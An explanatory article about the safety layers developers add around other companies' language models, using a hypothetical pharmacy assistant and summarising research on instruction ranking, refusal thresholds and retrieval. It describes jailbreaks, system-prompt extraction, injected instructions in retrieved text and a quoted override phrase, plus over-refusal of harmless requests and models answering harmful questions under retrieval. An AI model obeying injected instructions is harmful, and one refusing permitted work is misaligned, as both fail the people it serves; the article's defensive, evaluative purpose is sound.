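# Safety measures that application developers add to other companies' AI models, and what happens when the models change

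## What does a developer add to another company's model, and who controls which part?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Most organisations lack the money and computing power to train a capable one, so most applications that use a language model run on one that another company trained. The provider is the company that trains a model and sells access to it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The developer is the person or organisation that builds an application on a model it did not train. The application sends requests to the model and receives its answers through the provider's application programming interface (API), which lets one program communicate with another.

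Providers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and they run automatic checks on the traffic. Developers add standing instructions and reference documents, and often screen the model's inputs and outputs. These additions and the code that connects them make up the wrapper. The provider's safeguards and the wrapper act on the same request, but different organisations maintain them, and each sees only part of the other's work.

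A hypothetical pharmacy chain has a medication-information assistant on its website, which runs on a provider's API. A customer asks, "How many paracetamol tablets are too many?" Paracetamol (acetaminophen in the US) is a common painkiller that damages the liver in overdose. Most people who ask this have something like a toothache and want to know the limit, but a few may be thinking of harming themselves. The pharmacy wants to give the first group an accurate dose and the second a helpline, but it can't tell from the question alone which group a customer belongs to.

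### From the question to the answer

The question goes first to the pharmacy's own server, where an input filter checks it. A filter, or guard model, is a classifier separate from the main model. It sorts a request or an answer into categories such as violence or self-harm, often with an estimate of severity, and the surrounding code then blocks the text or lets it through. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that developers use the company's free moderation service or build their own filter. Someone also has to choose the threshold for blocking. Lowering it makes the pharmacy less likely to give a number of tablets to someone in danger, but more likely to give a customer with toothache a helpline instead of a dose. Suppose the pharmacy blocks only explicit mentions of self-harm, so that the paracetamol question passes.

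The pharmacy's code next searches a collection of patient leaflets that its pharmacists have approved. A common method converts the question and every passage into long lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The code then picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's and copies them into the model's input. This is called retrieval, or retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). It does not change the model, and the passages play no part in later requests unless the code sends them again. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering*, a guide for developers, lists two common reasons to use retrieval: it gives the model information that was not in its training data, and it lets the developer restrict the answer to chosen sources. Both reasons apply to the pharmacy, because a leaflet may have changed since the model was trained, and no pharmacist has approved what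 the model learned about painkillers from the web.

The code then assembles the full input. At its head stands the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, which go to the model with every request. OpenAI suggests that these describe the assistant's identity, then its rules, then some examples of good answers, with background material near the end, and that tags mark where each document begins and stops. For the paracetamol question, a shortened version of the input might look like this:

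| Part of the input | Text | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | You are the medication assistant of a pharmacy chain. Answer only from the leaflets supplied. Do not recommend prescription medicines. If a customer mentions an overdose or self-harm, give the emergency number and the helpline first. | The pharmacy |
| Retrieved passage | Paracetamol 500 mg, patient leaflet. Adults: one or two tablets every four to six hours, no more than eight in 24 hours. After an overdose, get medical help at once, even if you feel well. | The pharmacy's document search |
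| Question | How many paracetamol tablets are too many? | The customer |

The model receives all of this as one sequence of text with markers between the parts, and training makes it give some parts priority over others. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, sets out the intended ranking. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, then messages that OpenAI inserts, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. OpenAI calls the developer's system prompt the "developer message" and uses "system message" for its own insertions. Quoted text and the output of tools have no authority, so a line in a leaflet telling the model to disregard its instructions should have no effect. Unquoted plain text in the developer message does count as an instruction, so a passage that the pharmacy pastes in without marking it as a quotation could have the same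 authority as the pharmacy's own instructions. OpenAI revised the *Model Spec* on August 18, 2026, and its *Model Release Notes* list no change to this ranking.

The pharmacy's software then sends the assembled input to the provider, which runs its own checks. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes the classifiers behind these checks as smaller automated AI systems that detect when someone asks for a restricted task or when the model produces a harmful output. On the Claude Fable models, Anthropic's most capable line on general sale, such checks run on every request. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that they cover everything the model takes in, including files and search results, so material that the customer never typed can set off a block. The restricted areas include a large share of questions in toxicology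 and drug design, and a pharmacy's leaflets on overdose cover closely related subjects.

When one of these classifiers declines a request, the pharmacy's code gets a normal, successful response rather than an error, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. One field marks the response as a refusal, and another usually names the policy area, such as biology. Anthropic warns that beneficial life-sciences work can trigger the biology category. The developer can arrange in advance for another model to take over. This is a form of routing, which means sending a request to one of several models or configurations according to rules the provider sets. The response includes the name of the model that answered. Later requests in the same conversation may then go straight to the substitute for about an hour. If a classifier declines a customer's question about paracetamol, the customer's next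 question, about cough syrup, could therefore go to a model that the pharmacy never tested.

OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a system introduced with GPT-5 that classifies requests by risk and can hold back an answer while further checks run. If the pharmacy gives each customer an anonymous identifier, OpenAI can cut off one abusive customer. After repeated violations, it can cut off the whole organisation. OpenAI also reserves the right to change its criteria as usage evolves or new models come out. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* adds that a delayed or withheld answer does not by itself mean OpenAI has found a violation.

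If the request passes, the model generates an answer, which its safety tuning influences. A model first learns to continue text from a very large collection of documents. The provider then trains it further on conversations, adjusting its weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make the answers the provider wants more likely. Safety tuning is the part of this further training that teaches the model to refuse or redirect harmful requests. It produces a tendency spread through the weights, not a list of banned topics that a developer could look up or edit. How that tendency affects a given answer depends on the whole input, including the leaflet and the system prompt.

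The provider's aims for this training are easier to find than its results. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which no developer can override, from defaults, which developers and users can adjust. The company acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match the document, partly because training cannot cover every situation that comes up in real use. OpenAI also notes that the model rarely has information about the user's full situation or the protections outside the model. The pharmacy may already have screened the paracetamol question for signs of self-harm, but unless the input includes that information, the model has to respond as though nobody had.

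The provider can still intervene while the model is writing. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that, since the Claude 4 models, classifiers can stop an answer while it is streaming to the application. Anthropic tells developers to discard the incomplete answer. This matters for medical information because an answer that gives the eight-tablet limit but stops before the advice about overdose is worse than no answer.

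The finished text returns to the pharmacy, whose output filter can check any dose against the leaflet, or catch the name of a prescription medicine, before the customer sees anything. OpenAI's guide also recommends that a person review outputs wherever possible, especially in high-stakes fields, but this is hard to do on a website that answers customers within seconds. For some questions, a more practical option from the same guide is to return a validated document instead of newly written text. The pharmacy could use the model only to find the right leaflet, and then show the leaflet.

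### Who controls each step, and who can see it

| Step | Who controls it and can change it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | The pharmacy, or its supplier if the filter is a bought-in service | The pharmacy; a bought-in filter's inner workings only to the supplier |
| Document search | The pharmacy | The pharmacy |
| Assembly of the input | The pharmacy, except for the question and anything the provider inserts | The pharmacy sees its own parts, the provider's systems receive everything, the customer usually sees only the question |
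| Provider's input checks and routing | The provider; the pharmacy can set some options, such as a fallback model | The provider; the pharmacy sees some of the outcomes |
| Generation | The provider controls the weights; the pharmacy chooses the model and most of the input | The provider; the pharmacy sees the output |
| Provider's output checks | The provider | The provider; the pharmacy sees that an answer stopped, and sometimes why |
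| Output filter | The pharmacy, or its supplier | The pharmacy; a bought-in filter's inner workings only to the supplier |
| Answer on the website | The pharmacy | The pharmacy and the customer |

The exception in the row on assembly comes from the *Model Spec*. OpenAI may insert system messages that outrank the developer's instructions, and developers may not know these messages exist. OpenAI also notes that the model in an API application cannot determine whether there is an end user separate from the developer, or what that user eventually sees.

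Neumann and Singh (2026) argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that each party in an AI supply chain can usually see and control only the components it manages, and that typically nobody can observe them all. They give the example of a hypothetical mental-health chatbot at a company. An employee writes of feeling overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the combination as a mental-health crisis, and the model writes a response to a crisis. The employee's passing complaint about stress ends up as a formal report in the company's files. No component has to malfunction for this to happen, and someone who tested only the model would have had no reason to expect it.

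Outside investigators see less than developers do. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines what nine providers and seven serving companies disclose about changes to their systems. Abraham and Bucknall could not see the providers' system prompts, classifiers or internal infrastructure. They also did not measure routing, because no provider in their sample discloses in its API responses how it assigns requests. Anthropic's fallback is a partial exception because it names the substitute model, but it covers only rerouting after a refusal.

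### Why developers add layers and seldom retrain

A provider sells the same model to a pharmacy, a law firm and a video game maker, so its safety tuning has to suit all of them. Much of what the pharmacy needs would be wrong for the others. Many countries forbid advertising prescription medicines to the public, so the pharmacy's assistant has to avoid anything that resembles an advertisement for them. The assistant also has to follow the pharmacists' rules about which questions must go to a person, and it needs information about recalls and revised leaflets issued long after the model was trained. To protect its brand, the pharmacy wants a certain tone and no recommendations for competitors. A developer can meet all of these needs with a system prompt, a document search and a filter, without access to the model's weights.

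Developers can instead change the model itself by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on their own examples. Some providers offer this as a service, and anyone can do it with a model whose weights are public, but few developers seem to do so. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) examined 20 deployed agents, systems in which a model carries out tasks with some independence, and found that 14 used off-the-shelf models without further training. Two of the teams said existing models already met their requirements. Five agents used supervised fine-tuning, three of them only for selected business clients, and four of the five still combined the fine-tuned model with off-the-shelf ones. The remaining agent, built for scientific discovery, used a model trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts.

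Twenty cases are a small sample, and agents differ from question-answering assistants, but the pattern fits developers' practical incentives. The pharmacy can rewrite a system prompt in an afternoon and reuse it with next year's model, whereas it would have to repeat fine-tuning and the associated testing for every new model. Developers therefore usually leave the provider's safety tuning unchanged and add their own safety measures through written instructions and filters.

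### Chatbots, APIs and hosts

A provider's chatbot may use the same model that developers reach through the API, but the provider adds its own wrapper to the chatbot. Anthropic's apps, for example, begin every conversation with a system prompt. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company updates this prompt periodically and that the updates do not apply to the API. Safeguards can also differ. When a check blocks a request to a Fable model, Anthropic's apps by default switch to another model where the category allows it, while a developer on the API has to set up any such switch. So a pharmacy manager who tries the paracetamol question in the Claude app and likes the answer has tested Anthropic's wrapper and learned rather little about the pharmacy's.

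Some developers don't deal with the provider but go through a host, a company that runs models, often other companies' models, on its own machines. Examples are AWS Bedrock, Together AI and Microsoft's Azure, which sells access to OpenAI's models. A host can add another layer of safeguards. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes a system that checks the prompt and the answer for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and grades each on four levels from safe to high. A blocked prompt produces an error, and a blocked answer comes back with a marker and usually no text. According to Microsoft's *Default safety policies*, the default settings apply to all models, and developers can adjust them for each deployment. If the filter is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered. Microsoft reports the failure in a field of the response, which helps only if the developer's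 code checks that field.

Hosts may also get safety updates later than the provider's own platform. On August 6, 2026, Anthropic updated its biology classifier for the Fable models in its own apps and on its own platform, with the versions on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds "to follow". Until the cloud versions were updated, two pharmacies could send the same question to the same model and face different checks, depending on where each had bought access.

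A provider's good safety results may not mean that an application built on its model is safe. OpenAI stresses that its *Model Spec* describes the model and not the entire product. Neumann and Singh add that tests of separate components miss what happens when the components interact, while a test of the finished application may reveal a failure but not its cause. The pharmacy has added a system prompt, leaflets and two filters to a model that somebody else tested without them, so the safety results may not apply to the assistant on its website. Even if they apply today, they may not apply later, because the provider can change the model, its checks or its routing while the pharmacy's own code stays the same.

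## What does a system prompt change about when a model refuses?

A system prompt can't block a message the way a filter can. A model that had only learned to continue text would not reliably follow the pharmacy's rule "Do not recommend prescription medicines" over a customer's "ignore the rules above". Providers make such rules more effective by training their models to rank instructions by where they come from.

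### How models learn to rank instructions

This training is fairly recent. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued that many attacks on AI applications worked because models often gave a developer's system prompt the same priority as text from users and third parties. They retrained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples in which instructions at different levels of priority either agreed or clashed. For the agreeing examples, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in Spanish" into pieces, placed the pieces at different levels, and trained the model to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. For the clashing examples, they trained it to answer as though it had never seen the lower-priority instruction, or to refuse if no such answer was possible.

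Retraining improved the model's resistance to attempts to extract the system prompt by 63%. Its resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, improved by more than 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. The retrained model also refused or ignored some harmless requests.

OpenAI's newer method uses reinforcement learning. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) starts from rules simple enough for a short program to check, such as a ban on one word. An attacking model writes a user message meant to make the model in training break the rule, then revises the message based on the result. The model in training earns a reward when the program finds that it followed the rule. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a maths tutor whose developer has forbidden it to give away answers.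 When a student working on a factoring problem writes "Just give me the answer pretty please", the model should help without giving the answer.

Guo and colleagues define the intended behaviour with sets. Let B₀ be all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that the instructions at level i allow, counting down from the highest level. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any response satisfies both, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁.

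Each level of instructions narrows the range of acceptable responses, but the model should ignore an instruction that would leave none. For example, a pharmacy's assistant answers in Spanish if a customer asks it to. If the customer asks it to recommend a prescription antibiotic and the pharmacy prohibits that, no response can satisfy both, so the assistant follows the pharmacy's rule.

A model can earn rewards on rules like "never reveal the password" by refusing whenever a password comes up. The researchers therefore added tasks in which a harmless request looks forbidden and a refusal counts as a failure. Without these tasks, the model's score for avoiding needless refusals dropped from 0.950 to 0.831, and its score for helpfulness in safety-sensitive conversations from 0.773 to 0.613. How a model responds to a developer's prohibitions therefore depends partly on training examples the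 developer never sees.

Retraining GPT-5-Mini on the full set of tasks raised its average score on 16 tests of instruction ranking from 84.1% to 94.1%. Paid human attackers, who could refine their attempts, succeeded on 11.7% of tasks, down from 36.2%. The model followed the developer in 95% of conflicts between a developer and a user, up from 83%, but its score on conflicts between OpenAI's system messages and a developer's instructions stayed at 86%. Add-ons such as repeating the developer's rule after the user's message helped the original model, but some add-ons made the retrained one worse, so a prompt tuned to one model may not suit its successor.

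### How reliably models keep the order

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between instructions. When a user's request conflicted with the system prompt, the models followed the system prompt 84.6% of the time on average. The rate was 98.3% for GPT-5.4 and 60.4% for the open-weight Qwen 3 235B. The average fell to 69.6% when the competing instruction was in text returned by a tool, which matters for applications that retrieve documents.

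The models followed restrictions on topic and stance, which make up most of the pharmacy's rules, 93.8% of the time. When the system prompt required certain details and the user wanted them left out, the models kept them only 68.7% of the time. A customer who writes "just the number, skip the warnings" is making that kind of request, and the pharmacy would want the answer to include the overdose warning anyway.

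The wording of a rule also affects how often models follow it. On a shared set of direct conflicts, models followed a plainly stated rule 78.3% of the time. Adding clauses that told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule raised this to 93.2%. When the prompt also scripted the refusal, the score fell to 85.0%, and for DeepSeek V3.1 it fell from 88.6% to 41.1%. To pass this last version, a model had to both follow the rule and give the scripted refusal, so the lower score doesn't mean that models broke the original rule more often. It does suggest that developers should separately test scripted responses, such as the pharmacy's instruction to give the emergency number and the helpline first.

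McCauley and colleagues used mostly harmless conflicts because they wanted to separate obedience to the system prompt from general safety behaviour. The pharmacy can learn from their results that a good model will usually obey its rules, but not whether a rule about safety makes the model any better at recognising a dangerous request.

### Two ways to refuse more harmful requests

Suppose the pharmacy adds "Put safety first" to its system prompt, and the assistant then refuses more harmful requests. The increase could be because the model has become better at recognising them, or because it now refuses more of everything, including questions from people with toothache.

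Signal detection theory, which psychologists also use to study eyewitness memory, separates these possibilities. Imagine that the model gives every request a danger score and refuses any request above a threshold. Harmful requests score higher on average, but the two groups overlap. The distance between the groups is the model's discriminability, d′. The position of the threshold is its refusal criterion, c. Two observed rates are enough to calculate both:

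d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −(z(H) + z(FA)) / 2

The hit rate, H, is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and the false-alarm rate, FA, is the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, where 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. A model that refuses 84% of harmful requests and 16% of safe ones has a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0. If a new prompt raises these rates to 93% and 31%, d′ is still about 2, but c falls to about −0.5. The lower c means that the model refuses more readily, and the nearly unchanged d′ means that it distinguishes harmful requests from safe ones no better than before.

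### What 72 system prompts did to 13 models

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, ran this analysis on 13 models. They wrote eight families of system prompt, each with a different priority:

- Answer: give direct, useful answers.
- Refuse: turn down harmful requests.
- Clarify: ask when the intent is unclear.
- Evidence: answer only what the available information supports.
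- Hierarchy: follow higher-ranking instructions.
- Source Isolation: treat quoted or retrieved text as untrusted.
- Safe Help: offer a safe alternative to a harmful request.
- Transform: classify or translate a harmful text without acting on it.

Each family had three levels of clarity. A vague prompt only named the priority ("Be safety-first when responding"), an explicit one stated when it applied, and the third level added what to do in unclear cases. Each level had three wordings, for a total of 72 prompts.

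The requests came from three public test sets. HarmBench supplied 400 harmful requests, and XSTest supplied 200 harmful requests and 250 safe ones that look dangerous. The researchers used these 600 harmful and 250 safe requests to calculate d′ and c. They used the third set, IHEval, only to study types of response. Its 2,520 items cover conflicting instructions and instructions inside other text. The requests stayed the same while the system prompt changed, so differences in results between prompts can't come from some requests being harder than others.

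The table gives effect sizes as partial η², which is the variation a factor accounts for divided by the sum of that variation and the variation left unexplained. The denominator differs between factors, so the figures in a column don't add up to 1.

| Factor | Effect on discriminability (d′) | Effect on refusal criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|
| Which model | .914 | .942 |
| Prompt family | .080 | .286 |
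| Clarity of the prompt | .014 (not statistically significant) | .188 |

Discriminability (d′) and the criterion (c) both depended most on the choice of model. Among the ten open-weight models, which all faced the full 850 requests, d′ ranged from 0.98 for a distilled DeepSeek model to 3.02 for Gemma-4-31B. The system prompt mostly affected c, which averaged .553 under Answer prompts and .302 under Refuse prompts and was lower under Refuse prompts for all 13 models. d′ differed a little between prompt families, from 2.46 under Answer prompts to 2.25 under Evidence prompts, but most comparisons found no reliable difference, and the direction varied from model to model.

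Clearer prompts also made models more likely to refuse. Average c fell from .506 for vague prompts to .435 for explicit ones and .363 for those with a fallback, while d′ barely changed (2.36, 2.35 and 2.41). Gupta and Tanwisuth attribute this to clarity, but models may have refused more because more of the prompts mentioned refusal. In the published prompts, none of the vague versions contains the word "refuse", while the fallback versions in seven of the eight families name refusing or declining as an option.

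### What the shift costs

We can convert the averages into numbers of customers by holding d′ at 2.46 and moving c from its average under Answer prompts to its average under Refuse prompts. Rearranging the two formulas gives z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(FA) = −d′/2 − c. We then assume 100,000 requests, of which 1% are harmful.

| | Answer prompts (c = .553) | Refuse prompts (c = .302) |
|---|---|---|
| z(H) | 0.677 | 0.928 |
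| Harmful requests refused | 75.1% | 82.3% |
| z(FA) | −1.783 | −1.532 |
| Safe requests refused | 3.7% | 6.3% |
| Refusals among 1,000 harmful requests | 751 | 823 |
| Refusals among 99,000 safe requests | about 3,700 | about 6,200 |

The stricter prompt stops about 72 more harmful answers and causes about 2,500 more false refusals, or roughly 35 for each harmful answer stopped. That may well be worthwhile for the pharmacy, if a harmful answer means telling someone in danger how many tablets to take and a false refusal means that someone with toothache sees a helpline number and has to read the leaflet. A video game maker would probably decide differently.

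A model with better discriminability could provide the same safety with far fewer false refusals. With Gemma-4-31B's d′ of 3.02, a model could refuse about 89% of the harmful requests while keeping false refusals at 3.7%. In the example, that would stop about 140 more harmful answers than the Answer prompts do, without refusing more safe questions. A developer who is unhappy with both error rates should therefore try a different model before rewriting the system prompt.

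The example probably overstates both false refusals and harmful answers. XSTest's safe requests were chosen because they look dangerous, while a pharmacy's customers mostly ask about things like cough syrup, so a real website would see fewer false refusals. The analysis also counts any response to a harmful request other than a refusal as a miss, even if the model asks a clarifying question or offers a safe alternative.

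### Responses other than yes or no

Gupta and Tanwisuth also sorted about 2.4 million responses into six types. For each type, the table compares the prompt family designed to produce it with all the other families. "Following higher-ranking instructions" covers responses in which the model openly puts those instructions first, and "treating quoted text as data" covers responses in which it openly declines to follow instructions in quoted text.

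| Type of response | Share under other families | Share under the matching family |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Refusal | 15.5% | 20.8% |
| Clarifying question | 32.3% | 47.4% |
| Safe alternative | 2.77% | 6.75% |
| Following higher-ranking instructions | 1.32% | 9.12% |
| Treating quoted text as data | 0.23% | 0.96% |

Every family of system prompts made its intended response more common, but none came close to guaranteeing it. Even when the prompts were meant to make models ask for clarification, the models did something else more than half the time.

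The increase in clarifying questions could be the most useful result for the pharmacy. A refusal threshold can't separate two customers who type the same sentence about paracetamol, but a question such as "Have you already taken any?" might. The experiment couldn't measure this benefit because it scored only the model's response to the request, not what the model would have done with the customer's reply. Clarify prompts had a slightly lower d′ than Answer prompts, perhaps partly because asking a question when the correct response was to refuse counted as a miss.

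The figures for the six types need more caution than those for the criterion. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, labelled the responses without seeing the requests. Its labels agreed fairly well across three versions of its instructions, but that shows only consistency. One person checked 105 responses and chose the same label as the model for 72. The model agreed on 18 of the 21 responses that the person called refusals, but on only 5 of the 27 they called safe alternatives, so the true share of safe alternatives could be far from the figure in the table.

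The evidence on the most capable models is also limited. To save money, Gupta and Tanwisuth calculated d′ and c for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from only 28 to 30 XSTest requests each. Only eight of the 28 requests that all 13 models shared were harmful, so Gemini's very high d′ of 4.08 means little. The main pattern doesn't depend on these three models, since the effect of prompt family among the other ten was .063 for d′ and .360 for c. It is less certain that the best current models follow the same pattern. Real system prompts also combine several priorities with conversation history and retrieved documents, which none of the 72 tested prompts did.

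### When a safety instruction improves discrimination

On long inputs, a safety instruction can do more than move the threshold for refusal. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, studied harmful requests whose purpose becomes clear only when the model combines information from several places in inputs of up to 64,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). They then added a system prompt that asked the model to consider the potential harm of the combined information before responding. They also measured refusals of 100 harmless but sensitive queries at three input lengths.

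| Model | Harmful requests not fulfilled, without and with the prompt | Harmless queries refused, without and with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20b | 68% → 97% | 4.7% → 11.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% → 76% | 3.3% → 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78% → 99% | 2.3% → 13.3% |

GPT-4.1 improved on both counts, which a shift in the threshold alone can't produce. The other two models refused more harmless queries, with GPT-5.2 refusing nearly six times as many. But d′ calculated from these rates increased for all three models, from about 2.1 to 3.1 for GPT-oss-20b, from 1.0 to 2.8 for GPT-4.1, and from 2.8 to 3.4 for GPT-5.2.

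These values are rough and are not comparable with Gupta and Tanwisuth's. Fu and colleagues counted a response to a harmful request as safe if it did not fully carry out the request, but counted a harmless query as refused only if the model refused it completely. A prompt that merely made every answer more guarded would therefore score too well. The increase for GPT-4.1 is too large to dismiss for this reason, but the increase for GPT-5.2 might not be.

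The two studies' results probably differ because the instruction from Fu and colleagues made the models stop and assess the information as a whole, which they were not already doing. Without the instruction, the models nearly always refused the same harmful requests when a passage stated them outright. In a separate test with harmless material, GPT-oss-20b pieced the scattered information together correctly almost every time. It could therefore work out the purpose of a request, but it often did not refuse when that purpose was harmful. In HarmBench and XSTest, the request is stated openly and safety tuning already applies to it, so an instruction to "prioritise safety" adds less.

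Safety policies written for specific categories of harmful content may also improve discrimination. When Guo and colleagues gave the retrained GPT-5-Mini a policy for each category, such as harassment or personal data, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7% and helpfulness stayed about the same. The original GPT-5-Mini did worse even with the same policy in its system prompt, so the improvement came from the provider's training and the written policy together. A policy for one category can also specify which requests to answer and which to refuse, which Gupta and Tanwisuth's general prompts did not. The pharmacy could replace "be careful with overdose questions" with the pharmacists' own rule: give the maximum dose on the leaflet to anyone who asks, and give the helpline to anyone who mentions having taken more. No experiment has yet compared general and specific safety prompts using d′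 and c.

### Roles, permissions and long prompts

Other studies confirm that safety wording makes models refuse more requests they should answer. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) found that prompts emphasising safety increased false refusals on three test sets. *AOR-Bench* (2026) found the same tendency in most of the spoken-input models it tested, though one, MiMo-Audio, hardly reacted to the system prompt.

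Many system prompts also assign the model a role, or persona. The pharmacy's prompt begins with one: "You are the medication assistant of a pharmacy chain." According to *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), a "Safety Monitor" persona raised refusals of jailbreak attempts from 53.2% to 70.9% on one test set. As with "Put safety first", that figure alone doesn't show whether the model recognised jailbreaks better or had a lower threshold for refusing. *Persistent Personas?* (2025), which reports both kinds of error, found that at the start of a conversation, models with a persona followed more harmful requests and refused more harmless ones than the same models without one. Fewer hits and more false alarms mean a lower d′, which a shift in the threshold alone can't explain. As conversations went on, the models refused more of the harmful requests, but in conversations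 centred on the persona they also refused more of the harmless ones.

Some applications need the model to refuse less often. Criminal courts, for instance, have to process detailed accounts of violence. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) compared five system prompts for Llama-3.3-70B, from none at all to one that explicitly permitted sensitive content. Refusals fell further when the system prompt was in the same language as the request, which a developer with customers in several countries could easily overlook. The study also found that refusals varied by chance, so it averaged its refusal rates over three samples. A pharmacy manager who tries a new prompt once on the paracetamol question therefore learns very little about how often the model will refuse to answer it.

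Instructions that never mention safety can also change when a model refuses. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), models asked to judge whether texts were offensive tended to refuse more often when the prompt didn't insist on an answer. Gemma2-9B refused about 40% of the time under those prompts.

Developers tend to add a rule after every incident, so system prompts grow. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) had models write a short essay under 10 to 160 rules that a program could check, most of them about words to include or avoid. By 80 rules, almost no responses satisfied every rule. The models may still have followed most of the rules, since a model that kept each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, would satisfy all 80 in fewer than 2% of its answers. But a pharmacy with 80 rules should expect nearly every answer to break at least one, and the broken rule could be an important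 one.

*Instruction Capacity* (2026) summarizes evidence that models follow instructions less well as inputs get longer and conversations go on, not just as rules are added, and that an instruction's place in the list also affects whether they follow it. *Prompt Governance?* (2026), a review of research on system prompts, adds that conflicting guidelines make outputs less stable, and that models sometimes follow a lower-ranking instruction more reliably than a higher-ranking one. So an old rule that contradicts a new one may do more harm than a rule that is just unnecessary.

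Evidence from assistants in actual use is scarcer. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) studied an assistant built on GPT-4o that helped people reflect on set activities, and compared its behaviour with the system prompts its developers had written. Numerical rules had an effect. The assistant averaged 3.8 sentences a turn when told to "avoid long responses" and 2.3 when limited to two sentences. Rules about manner worked less well. The assistant became only somewhat less inclined to validate whatever people told it, and instructions to challenge them had no effect.

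That evidence comes from one older model under two prompts, and the rules were more about conversation than safety. The pharmacy's prompt could still contain the same two sorts of rule. "Give the helpline number in the first sentence if a customer mentions an overdose" is specific enough for the pharmacy to count how often the assistant complies. "Be alert to signs of distress" is harder to check, and the assistant could fail to follow it for months before anyone noticed.

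## Does retrieval make an application safer?

The pharmacy has an obvious reason to expect its leaflets to make the assistant safer. Language models sometimes produce plausible but false statements, called hallucinations, and a wrong dose could hurt someone. *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting* (2025), a study of AI for neurology, gives the usual reasoning that retrieval reduces hallucination by basing the model's answers on vetted reference material. By that reasoning, answers based on leaflets that pharmacists have checked should be safe too.

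Retrieval mostly makes an application safer for ordinary questions. But an assistant also has to refuse or redirect some questions, and models with retrieval have often refused fewer of these, even when the retrieved documents were harmless.

### What retrieval does for accuracy

Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, tested retrieval from the German guideline for oral cancer. They put 50 clinical questions to five models, once without retrieval and once with the five most relevant passages from the guideline. An automated judge, Claude Sonnet 5, compared each answer with the guideline's answer, without information about which answers had used retrieval.

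Retrieval cut the share of answers with hallucinated content from 42% to 4%. All five models improved, including GPT-5, which went from 28% to 4%. Average accuracy rose by 0.64 points on a five-point scale, but the gains for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, which already scored well, were not statistically significant. When the researchers gave DeepSeek exactly the right section of the guideline, it scored 4.96 and hallucinated nothing, so some of the remaining errors came from the search rather than the model.

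Surgeons who rated the answers found a similar gain in accuracy, but they could tell with 98.5% accuracy which answers had used the guideline, so their expectations may have partly shaped their ratings. The fall in hallucination is also probably larger than the pharmacy would see. The system prompt asked for the guideline's official recommendation grades where possible, and a third of the questions were about such grades. A model without the guideline would often have to guess them, whereas it could have learned the maximum dose of paracetamol from thousands of web pages.

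*Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* (2025) found a smaller benefit. Retrieval raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 on 488 Swedish medical questions from 52% to 66%. The benchmark's creators warn that they knew what kind of questions to expect and could choose documents to match. They also warn that the result doesn't make a model safe for clinical use.

### Harmful questions with harmless documents

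Neither medical test included questions that a model should refuse. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) asked eleven models 5,592 such questions, with and without passages from English Wikipedia. For each question, they used a keyword search to pick the five most relevant paragraphs out of about 20 million, and instructed the model to answer only from those. They then used a safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, to judge the answers.

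Eight of the eleven models behaved markedly differently with retrieval, mostly less safely. Of the other three, Zephyr had so little safety training left that adding documents made little difference, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rarely gave unsafe answers with or without retrieval. The third, Gemma-7B, looked safe because it was bad at using documents. It refused 22% of harmless questions whose answers were in the passages, while no other model refused more than 5%.

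The results for Llama-3-8B, one of the safest models without documents, can be broken down by the kind of document it received. An and colleagues counted a set of five passages as unsafe if at least one of them contained a harmful answer to the question. That was true of 5.3% of the sets. The overall rate of unsafe answers is then

P(unsafe answer) = 0.947 × 0.079 + 0.053 × 0.315 ≈ 0.075 + 0.017 ≈ 0.092

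| Llama-3-8B | Questions (approx.) | Unsafe answers | Number of unsafe answers (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 5,590 | 0.3% | 17 |
| All documents | 5,590 | 9.2% | 510 |
| – safe documents | 5,300 | 7.9% | 420 |
| – unsafe documents | 300 | 31.5% | 90 |

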